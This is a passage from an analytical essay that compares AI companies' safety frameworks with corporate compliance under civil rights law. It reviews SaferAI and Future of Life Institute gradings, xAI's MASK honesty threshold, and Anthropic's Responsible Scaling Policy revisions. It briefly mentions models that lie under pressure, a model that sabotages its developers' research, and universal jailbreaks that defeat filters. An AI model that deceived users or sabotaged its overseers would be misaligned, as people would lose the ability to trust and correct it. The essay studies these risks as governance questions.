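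Another question in the essay is how power affects which symbols of compliance become standard. If firms copied whatever looked legitimate, hiring targets could have spread as readily as training courses. Employers had reason to prefer the courses, which leave managers free to promote whom they like. The more this preference explains the spread of the courses, the less accidental the process looks, and the harder it is to distinguish legal endogeneity from the deliberate strategies McBarnet described.

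The essay also leaves open whether legal reforms could limit the process. Edelman placed some hope in plaintiffs' lawyers and urged them to point out a structure's defects in each case. Nakamura, who has experience on both sides of such cases, considers this effective because overloaded judges and regulators have little time to search a long record themselves. *McDowell* shows what a court can find when it knows who got an exemption, when the company first mentioned the rule, and whether the rule applied. But the court depends on an opponent who has a reason to look for these facts and a legal right to the company's records.

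### Which of the conditions AI frameworks meet

AI safety frameworks are ambiguous, but less uniformly than civil rights law. A word like "substantially" leaves a company far more room for interpretation than a fixed interval between tests does. Congress wrote the vague words in employment law and employers interpreted them, whereas an AI company writes and interprets its own framework. Zhu's comparison of successive frameworks suggests that companies have been making them more ambiguous.

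Outcomes are harder to measure for AI safety frameworks than for employment discrimination. Anyone with a company's personnel records can count the women in management each year, but frameworks are meant to prevent rare disasters. Suppose the chance of a disaster each year is 1 percent with weak safeguards and 0.1 percent with strong ones. The chance of five years without a disaster would then be 95 percent with weak safeguards and 99.5 percent with strong ones, so five years without a disaster would be almost no evidence of which kind a company had.

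Companies could make up for some of this with intermediate measures. An outsider can record how many hours experts need to break a model's misuse filters, or whether a hired team of hackers can copy its weights. These results don't measure the risk of catastrophe directly, but a company can do badly on them, which makes them more like a promotion target than a training course. A framework that committed the company to a published pass mark on a test run by someone else would weaken this condition considerably.

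Interested intermediaries also help shape AI safety frameworks, but the comparison with employment law is looser. Lawyers and policy staff draft the frameworks, and nonprofits such as METR advise on them and catalogue what they have in common. A practice can become standard this way before anyone knows whether it works. But several of these groups criticise the companies in public, and they don't earn their income by assuring clients that a committee will protect them in court. Auditors who depend on a company for fees or access fit Krawiec's description better.

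AI frameworks have had little time to reach the last stage of Edelman's process, in which officials accept a policy's existence as proof of compliance. The first frameworks appeared in 2023, and lawmakers have only recently begun to write them into statutes. In employment law, judges in the sampled appeal court opinions showed no deference until about fifteen years after the Civil Rights Act, long after the offices and procedures had begun spreading between firms.

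## How outside graders score the frameworks

The judges in Edelman's sample often accepted a company's policy without examining whether it worked. The nonprofits and academics who grade AI frameworks read them closely and give most low marks. But if a grader reads only the document, a company can raise its mark by rewriting the document.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria for SaferAI from a risk management scheme that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings, each worth a quarter of the total score: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Companies are graded on, for example, whether a board committee oversees risk decisions and whether they have stated the maximum risk they will accept.

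A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion if it doesn't address it, 25 percent for limited information, 50 percent for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75 percent or more for substantial detail. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, two others checked it for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

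Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Low marks were to be expected, since the graders were holding a young industry to the standards of much older ones. They also combined the highest mark any company had earned on each criterion, using the same weights, to see how much better companies could already do. A company that copied the highest-scoring passages for every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

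The gap is widest for governance, which covers committees, risk officers and audits. A company that copied the best governance passages would score 75 percent, against a median of 20 percent. For risk analysis and evaluation, the figures are 39 and 17 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can borrow governance practices from banks and nuclear operators, but that good ways to measure some AI risks may not exist yet.

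### How far drafting can raise a score

A hypothetical company starts with the marks SaferAI gave xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which total 16 percent. It then copies six passages from four other frameworks. The published weights show how much each passage would raise its score.

| Passage copied | Source | Mark on that criterion | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed description of security measures | Amazon | 0 → 90 | 2.4 |
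| A board committee makes the final risk decisions | Naver | 0 → 90 | 2.3 |
| Outside auditors check compliance every year | G42 | 10 → 90 | 2.0 |
| A trust outside the board receives safety reports | Anthropic | 0 → 75 | 1.9 |
| A committee of executives takes risk decisions | G42 | 0 → 90 | 1.4 |
| Tests every three months, or after a large gain in performance | Naver | 0 → 90 | 1.1 |

The total would rise by 11 points to 27 percent, which would put the company third, ahead of G42. If it copied all the best governance passages and nothing else, it would reach 31 percent, two points behind OpenAI.

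An honest company would then have to hire the auditors, convene the committees and run the tests on time. Those would be substantive changes, though the committees might approve every release. But the company would earn the points when it published the text, before anyone could know whether it had followed through. If it was only describing encryption it already used, it might not need to change its security.

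Four criteria are harder to satisfy by drafting because they ask for evidence that the company's measures work:

- proof that its security meets the standard it has set
- proof that its misuse safeguards do so, such as experiments showing how often they resist attempts to get around them
- evidence that its protections against a model acting on its own are good enough
- a justification, using risk modelling and test results, that its thresholds and safeguards together keep risk below the level it has said it will accept

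No company scored above 50 percent on any of these four criteria. Together they carry about 8 percent of the total weight, so a perfect result on all of them would add less to the total score than the six copied passages would. Even on these criteria, graders would read the company's account of its evidence rather than test the safeguards.

If companies were writing mainly to please graders, though, they would probably have earned more of the easy points. Google DeepMind scored 12 percent for governance and Meta 15 percent, and either could have done much better by describing a few more committees. This is some evidence against the prediction that companies will revise their frameworks to add whatever reviewers reward. One explanation is that companies care more about liability than about grades. Stelling and colleagues also found that 16 of the 65 top marks went to companies outside the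 leading five. They suggest that a company with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. Its position is somewhat like that of Krawiec's consultants, who advised on compliance programmes while helping to define what counted as a good one.

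### xAI's rise from zero

Changes in SaferAI's ratings partly support this example. TIME reported in July 2025 that xAI had risen from 0 to 18 percent since October 2024 and Meta from 14 to 22, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind had fallen. Some of this reflects a change of method, since SaferAI's first round had also counted system cards and research papers, and the second used more detailed criteria.

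In xAI's case, there is also the simple explanation that the company had published a framework. Its draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025) appeared in February and applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it didn't restrict any model that xAI was selling or building at the time. The company still gained most of the median score with this draft.

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it had promised in its draft framework to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack abilities, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. One would expect this sequence if a company softened a commitment as it began to constrain it. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because xAI had called the document a draft, had said it would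 replace it within three months, and may have started developing Grok 4 before February.

The August text also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the safeguards. SaferAI marked xAI down for this and for wording that gave the company more discretion, and xAI's total ended at 16 percent. Anthropic had also lost marks for weakening a security requirement days before it released its Claude 4 models. So SaferAI penalises weaker commitments, although xAI kept most of the points it had gained by having a framework at all.

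A grader who looks only for commitments can also underrate a company's conduct. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Google did some good safety research but scored comparatively low because its policies contained few solid commitments. Google DeepMind replied that the ratings left out many of its safety efforts.

### A pass mark for honesty

Graders ask for numerical thresholds that a model must meet before release, but they rarely get them. The final version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) included one. To guard against loss of control, xAI said it would deploy a model only if its "dishonesty rate" on a test called MASK was below 50%.

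MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure. According to *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, it has 1,000 public scenarios. The tester asks the model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then asks again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. For example, a model might say that a car has faulty brakes, but deny it when told to act as the dealer's sales assistant. Under xAI's criterion, a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would pass.

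The AI Lab Watch blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", the risk that a model pursues harmful goals its developers never intended. A model could refuse to lie to car buyers and still sabotage its developers' work. The author reported a week later that xAI had not replied.

xAI's framework does contain a partial defence. It describes loss-of-control scenarios as speculative and hard to specify, and argues that a tendency to deceive may make them more likely. That is reasonable, since people have more trouble supervising a model that lies to them. But it doesn't explain why lying almost half the time would be acceptable, or why this particular kind of lying would predict the dangerous kind. SaferAI made a similar objection. It commended the clarity of xAI's numbers, but gave the company only 10 percent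 for its quantitative thresholds, partly because xAI had not shown that they tracked the risk.

xAI reported in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) that it penalised deception during training and tested for it on "a modified version" of MASK. Modifying a public test can be reasonable, because a developer can train a model on the published questions. But a modified test may be easier to pass, and outsiders can't directly compare the result with scores on the original.

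xAI replaced its framework again with the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) in December, and xAI (2026) issued another version that took effect on 30 June. The Future of Life Institute, which stopped collecting evidence in early June 2026, found that no procedure connected a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about deployment. It called the thresholds effectively non-binding.

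### The AI Safety Index

For the institute's Summer 2026 index, seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators. Only four indicators concern frameworks, and these have the same headings as SaferAI's criteria. Another six concern risk assessment, where the institute asked reviewers to look at the tests companies had carried out, not the ones they had promised.

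| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Five companies got a better grade for their framework than for their testing, and only Google DeepMind got a worse one. This could be because the companies' documents are better than their practice, but the reviewers may also have graded testing more strictly. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- for frameworks without having published any, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation.

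xAI's results are more telling. The Future of Life Institute had given the company a D in July 2025, with a score of 1.23 out of a possible 4.3. A year and two new frameworks later, it got an F and 0.65. The panel and some indicators had changed, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a grader who considered more than the documents clearly didn't think the extra text had made xAI safer.

A company's overall score averages six areas, so it can also hide the loss of a single promise, even one that the graders consider very important. Anthropic scored 2.66 after dropping its unilateral pause commitment, compared with 2.64 a year earlier. Yet the index criticised Anthropic and three other companies for retreating from their pledges to pause, some of which now depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined frameworks across the industry.

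Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add safety controls. These objections matter more for the grades than for the finding about the four companies, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

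### Grading what companies disclose about their conduct

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that AI companies had kept each of eight commitments that the Biden administration secured from them, starting in July 2023. The commitments included having outsiders attack models to find weaknesses, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on safety tests.

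Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to 16 companies. A company got a point only if its own public documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies with the most advanced models.

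The lowest marks were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Their security may have been poor, but companies also have good reason to withhold details that could help thieves. Some signatories develop few models. A zero in this study therefore means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had acted.

This is closer to measuring conduct than SaferAI's study is, but it still depends on documents that companies choose to publish. A company could raise its score by writing a blog post about something it had done for years. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies control their own scores this way. They also could not establish whether the commitments had any effect, and recommended that signatories report what they had done differently as a result.

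### Who can overrule whom

A framework can set up all the right committees but give them no power. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) uses affordance analysis to look for this problem. An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for someone. A sign reading "please keep out" requests that people stay away, an open gate allows them in, and a wall refuses them entry.

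Coggins and colleagues classified the passages in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework by whether an action was requested, demanded, encouraged, discouraged, allowed or refused, and for whom. They considered the chief executive, a board committee, and the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders who review test results and recommend safeguards.

They found that the framework asked for tests for three kinds of risk but did not require any. It allowed the chief executive to reject the advisory group's recommendations or to decide without consulting the group. The only prohibition they recorded applied to the advisory group, which OpenAI said could not "filibuster" a decision by the company's leaders.

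SaferAI had given OpenAI 90 percent for having this group, the highest mark on that criterion. It gave OpenAI 50 percent on a separate criterion about people who can challenge management, and noted that leaders could act without the group. Both sets of graders read the text correctly, but a company earns credit under SaferAI's first criterion for having an advisory committee even if the committee cannot stop a release.

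Coggins and colleagues overstate their case in places. OpenAI's framework allows the board to reverse a decision by the chief executive, but they classify this provision as only a request, arguing that the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file". No voluntary policy could demand anything by that standard, so the lack of demands is weak evidence about OpenAI in particular. They also object that OpenAI prioritised only three of 24 categories in a general catalogue of AI risks, but OpenAI wrote this framework for severe harms and tests separately for problems such as bias and false answers.

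Their method is most useful for tracing who has authority. A reader could apply it to successive versions of a framework to see whether a revision removed someone's power to stop a release, even if every committee kept its name.

### The case for clear text

The graders know they may be rewarding good drafting. Stelling and colleagues reply that without specific commitments, outsiders cannot tell what a company will do, whether its plans are adequate, or whether it has kept its word.

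When xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, outsiders could accuse it of breaking a promise because its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. If the framework had said that xAI "may" share results, the company would have released the model in the same way, and nobody could have called it a breach. Zhu could likewise count weakened commitments only because earlier versions were firm enough for a reader to notice the change. A clear promise by one company also makes it harder for others to argue that such a promise is impractical.

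This is a good argument for precise wording, which can make a company's later conduct easier to check even when it doesn't immediately change what the company does. But a precise promise can be about the wrong thing, as the MASK criterion shows. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that a commitment state both its specific goal and what evidence would show that the company had met it.

Precise wording also helps outsiders most when they can see whether a company kept its promise. Anyone can notice a missing system card, but no one can tell from reading a framework whether the company's security would keep out a determined thief or whether its managers cut a round of testing short. Precise promises about security and testing give an auditor with inside access something definite to check, but they do little to help a grader who has only the text.

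## Anthropic's revisions of May 2025 and February 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic weakened a security requirement in a footnote to its policy, and SaferAI marked the company down for it. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped its promise to pause. It dated both revisions and gave reasons for them. Holden Karnofsky (2026), the adviser who led the rewrite, also described the disagreements inside the company in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Outsiders therefore have some evidence about Anthropic's practice as well as the text of its policy.

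Both revisions concern safeguards that Anthropic groups into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for all of Anthropic's models before May 2025. ASL-3 is mainly for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Each level has a deployment standard to prevent misuse and a security standard to prevent theft of the model weights.

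### A footnote about insiders

The ASL-3 security standard lists the attackers from whom Anthropic must protect its model weights, such as criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and its own employees. The revision of May 2025 narrowed which employees the standard covers. According to Anthropic's update log, the only insiders that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in effect from 31 March, explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". These are very capable employees who are working for a government or under its pressure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May and excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

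The new footnote defines "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. An employee counts as sophisticated if they have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic still had to guard against a salesperson who tried to copy the weights, but no longer against an engineer who could request temporary access to the servers that run the model, even though the engineer is much better placed to steal the weights.

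On 22 May, eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. If Anthropic had failed the security standard, its policy would have required it to find interim measures that gave the same level of assurance or, if it couldn't, delete the model's weights. It would also have had to pause training any model at least as capable.

Anthropic called the revision minor and published a marked-up comparison of the two texts. In the changelog, reproduced in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company explained why neither of the dangers behind ASL-3 required protection from these insiders. The weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought these people were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the model's filters, than through theft. It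 also thought the few employees able to steal the weights added little risk. The other danger was that a model able to automate AI research might sabotage the company from within, which wouldn't require anyone to steal it.

The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, since anyone with an account can attempt one. But an employee who copies the weights has to succeed only once and can then pass them to anyone. Anthropic could have made both arguments in October 2024, when it last decided which attackers the standard covered, and the changelog cites no test or incident since then.

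An earlier revision also made the policy easier to follow, but it had a clearer basis in experience. In October 2024, after a year of trying to follow the old rule, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, and it disclosed that it had finished one round three days late.

Critics objected mainly to the timing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thezvi wrote that Anthropic's requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient", and that openly abandoning a commitment was better than silently changing the policy just before a release. thezvi didn't specify which change this referred to. "Silently" would be too strong for version 2.2, which Anthropic logged and explained, although few customers were likely to read a footnote.

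The best evidence about practice comes from Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. He recalls confusion about what the security standard required. Some people thought it required that even technically skilled employees with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which he considers an unrealistic goal for the time available. Others had a less demanding standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without some of its main new controls.

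If the stricter reading was right, Anthropic would probably have missed its own standard on the day it released Opus 4, and the revision let it avoid a breach or a delay. If the looser reading was right, the revision described what the company was already doing. In either case, there is no sign that Anthropic removed a control or moved the release date. This evidence suggests that version 2.2 changed the document but not the practice. However, the revision came just before the old wording could have stopped a release, which is when critics who suspect creative compliance would expect it.

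### What Anthropic switched on with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic added new safeguards with the same release. It turned on classifiers, separate models that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block content that could help with weapons. It also set up vetting for customers who needed exemptions, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and monitored for new methods of attack. To protect the weights, it limited how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit.

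Anthropic had announced much of this plan seven months earlier, in October 2024, when it described four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of completed conversations, and a procedure for fixing jailbreaks quickly. A written requirement therefore came first, followed by a public plan and then working safeguards.

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without "something very much like the RSP", its Responsible Scaling Policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. Engineers then had to build the classifiers into products and keep them cheap to run, sales staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and partners that sell access to Claude had to run the same protections. He thinks many of these people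 would otherwise have put other work first.

The policy also required Anthropic to act on uncertain test results. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, but it could no longer make a good case that the model couldn't, so it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that wanted to avoid the policy's requirements could have used that uncertainty as an excuse to wait.

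This is a substantive change, and a participant attributes it to the framework. He works for the company, but he also says he is "pretty uncertain" whether the anti-jailbreak work deserved so much effort, and worries that the emphasis on protecting weights led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security. His account is evidence that the policy took up staff time and lost Anthropic some customers' goodwill, but not that it delayed Opus 4.

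### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0, which Anthropic presented as a comprehensive rewrite, removed the policy's opening commitment and its rules for pausing. Earlier versions had opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 spelled out the pause only for ASL-3. For more capable models the pause was implied, because the policy required safeguards that Anthropic had not yet defined but said it would define before training such a model.

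Anthropic also stopped promising security against theft by states. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic described as protection against such theft. In version 3.0, a comparable standard, roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, appears only among recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to these recommendations "unilaterally".

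To show how demanding the old requirements might become, Anthropic quoted RAND's judgment that level 5 is "currently not possible". That doesn't show that level 4 is impossible. Karnofsky makes the more relevant claim that Anthropic could not protect its weights from state-backed attackers within about two years without slowing down drastically. Yet in May 2025, three months after Karnofsky began arguing for the change, version 2.2 still described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

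The third removal concerned AI that automates research. Version 2.2 had a threshold for a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If Anthropic had such a model, it had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had made the risk from a model with harmful goals acceptable. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgment than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the affirmative case.

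The timing again fits the prediction that companies soften clauses shortly before they bind. But when Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that same day. Version 3.0 then made sabotage a separate risk category, which Anthropic must cover in regular reports. Much of the analysis is therefore still required, although Anthropic no longer has to show that the risk is acceptable.

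Version 3.0 also dropped some smaller promises from version 2.2, including commitments to rehearse incidents such as a pause in training and to notify the US government if a model needed more than baseline safeguards. It no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic now handles its legal duties in a separate document.

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors did. It also kept an executive responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for reporting breaches, a ban on contracts that stop staff from raising safety concerns, and a yearly outside check on whether it had followed its procedures.

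The main additions were Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Risk Reports are due every three to six months and cover all the models Anthropic offers to the public and some that only its staff use. Each report sets out what the models can do, how the safeguards work, how much risk remains, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. The Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these "public goals" rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress openly.

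These additions gave staff new work, and Karnofsky says the rewrite also changed their priorities. Teams were previously supposed to prepare for whatever would make the risk very low, while under the Roadmap they are to pursue goals they can probably reach. In his view, they could not do both. Version 3.0 was therefore a substantive change inside the company, even though it kept the existing safeguards and no release is known to have depended on it.

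### The clause about competitors

The promise to pause had included an exception for extreme emergencies since 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, shows that the second version of the policy broadened that exception.

By version 2.2, the exception was in a footnote. It applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because doing so would add little to the existing danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

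Version 3.0 replaced the footnote with commitments that depend on what competitors do. They cover, for example, the case where Anthropic develops a model that dramatically speeds up AI research but does not yet have the safeguards it recommends for such a model.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses the lead |
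| Rivals are close, and Anthropic knows little about their safeguards | Pause, unless it concludes that a rival is about to cross the threshold unprotected | No duty to delay, but it must report the risk |
| A rival has crossed the threshold with weak safeguards | May lower its own safeguards if it admits the danger and presses for regulation | No duty to delay, but the board must approve the Risk Report if the comparison with rivals is central to the decision |
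| All rivals at that level have strong safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches them |

Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Under version 2.2, that uncertainty favoured a pause, because Anthropic needed grounds for thinking a rival dangerous before it could use the exception. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must delay only if it has "clear evidence" of a lead or "strong evidence" that rivals are safe, so uncertainty favours going ahead. thezvi similarly complains that Anthropic used to reserve the right to follow a reckless rival across a threshold but may now be the first to cross.

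Anthropic also commits to making "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is markedly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Williams and Freund consider this a valuable addition and encourage other companies to copy it. Karnofsky expects less from the competitor commitments as a whole, and describes both their benefits and their drawbacks as "pretty low". He didn't want Anthropic to promise an expensive pause that depended on facts about rivals it could rarely establish.

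### Karnofsky's case against hard triggers

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. In his view, their main purpose was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He thinks the requirement to resist jailbreaks worked because it was ambitious but achievable, while the requirements for the next level produced less urgency because they were so far out of reach. Staff had to choose between projects that were unlikely to succeed and gradual improvements that would not meet the standard.

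Karnofsky also argues that these requirements gave Anthropic a reason to misjudge its own models. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, the policy would require a unilateral pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He says he felt this pressure, but he doesn't think Anthropic has made unreasonable calls.

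Such pressure matters most when test results are unclear, as they often are. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low. But a model that passes these tests might still be little help to someone in a laboratory, and laboratory trials take so long that newer models are out before the results arrive. Honest people could therefore disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a finding that it had would halt the company's main business.

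Version 3.0 reduces the pressure by softening the consequences of admitting that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky expects more candid Risk Reports because their writers don't have to reach a particular conclusion to keep the company running. This is plausible, but the pressure had two causes: crossing the threshold carried a heavy penalty, and the company that would face it decided whether a model had crossed. Anthropic could have kept the penalty and given that decision to an outside body. Instead, it removed most of the penalty and left the decision with its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

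The events of May 2025 also count against part of Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic had the same reason to find that Opus 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold, but it activated the safeguards without proof that the model was dangerous. Karnofsky could reply that Anthropic could bear the burden of those safeguards but not of the next ones. If so, a self-imposed trigger works only while the safeguards it requires are fairly easy to adopt, and it can't be relied on for the most dangerous models, which would need the most burdensome safeguards.

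Karnofsky's account suggests that the old promises influenced what Anthropic did. The ASL-3 requirements led to protections that he thinks the company would otherwise lack. The promise of a later pause had not stopped anything, but it put pressure on the people assessing risk. Karnofsky designed the replacement policy and so has reason to emphasise the old one's faults, yet he still describes a promise that people inside the company took seriously.

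### The charge of broken promises

Many outsiders had believed that Anthropic was bound to pause, partly because its employees said so. thezvi reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would stop. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, called the complaint an exceedingly lazy take and said the conditions were "very clear". He quoted the 2023 text, in which the company wrote "we commit to pause the scaling" whenever its scaling outran its safety procedures.

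Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Some, according to him, said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the weights from state-backed hackers. Those conversations were private, unlike Hubinger's comments and the 2023 text. Habryka argues that these assurances benefited Anthropic by making it more acceptable for people worried about AI to work there. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy set clear lines, not that they would never change.

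Habryka calls the policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic should not have published it or kept it. Like thezvi, he holds that a company can be right to abandon a promise and still be accountable for having made it. thezvi credits Anthropic with admitting the change before a model made it necessary, but expects the company to use rivals' behaviour as an excuse for almost any release, and has promised to admit publicly to being wrong if Anthropic ever makes an extended and costly pause.

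Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy and had said in writing that it might lower its safeguards if rivals did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He wants readers to judge each revision on its merits instead of treating any loosening as dishonourable. That is fair to ask of people assessing the new policy, but it doesn't help anyone who had relied on the old one.

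Williams and Freund describe their first reaction to version 3.0 as "rather negative", mainly because they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. In their view, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind if it had to pause, keep it but use the exception for competitors instead of pausing, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third option because the second would tempt the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They also value the Risk Reports, particularly for covering models that only employees use.

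Williams and Freund changed their view partly because they already believed Anthropic was unlikely to pause. For someone who thought a pause was likely, dropping that commitment is a greater loss. Anthropic could also have dropped it and still made other unilateral promises. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain level of ability. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

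### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. The table sorts the changes Anthropic listed, except for small style edits. A change counts as substantive if Anthropic had to act differently when the version took effect, gave someone a new power, or announced that it would do something differently. The rest count as drafting changes.

| Version and date | Listed change | Type | Reason |
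|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Redefines the automated-research threshold | Drafting | No known decision depended on it |
| | Changes how Anthropic uses staff feedback on Risk Reports | Drafting | Allows a looser process but doesn't require one |
| | Says Anthropic may pause in other circumstances | Drafting | It was already free to do so |
| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of a Risk Report | Substantive | Management no longer decides alone |
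| | Lets the trust approve the reviewers | Substantive | The trust previously had only a consultative role |
| | Requires regular briefings for the trust | Drafting | Anthropic says this "formalizes" the requirement, so briefings probably took place already |
| 3.3, 26 May | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Drafting | No known decision depended on it |
| | Changes when a new model needs its own risk analysis | Drafting | Anthropic can still publish as much as before |
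| | Changes terminology | Drafting | Mainly renames categories |
| 3.4, 8 July | Narrows the automated-research threshold | Drafting | No known decision depended on it |
| | Guarantees the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Substantive | Fewer people may see the full text |
| | Lets a Risk Report stop at a date up to 30 days before publication | Substantive | A report can leave out the latest models |
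| | Requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction | Drafting | Its previous report already did so |
| | Lets several outside reviewers divide a report | Drafting | Anthropic calls this a clarification |

Four of the fourteen changes are substantive. The two in version 3.2 strengthened the trust, a body outside management that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The two in version 3.4 relaxed duties that were less than five months old. Anthropic's reasons were that some information had become too sensitive to share with a growing workforce, and that very recent developments were hard to include in a thorough report.

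Some of the drafting changes could matter more than these because they change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set two tests for automated research. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress was twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help and automation was a plausible cause. For the second test, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate Anthropic had seen before AI contributed significantly.

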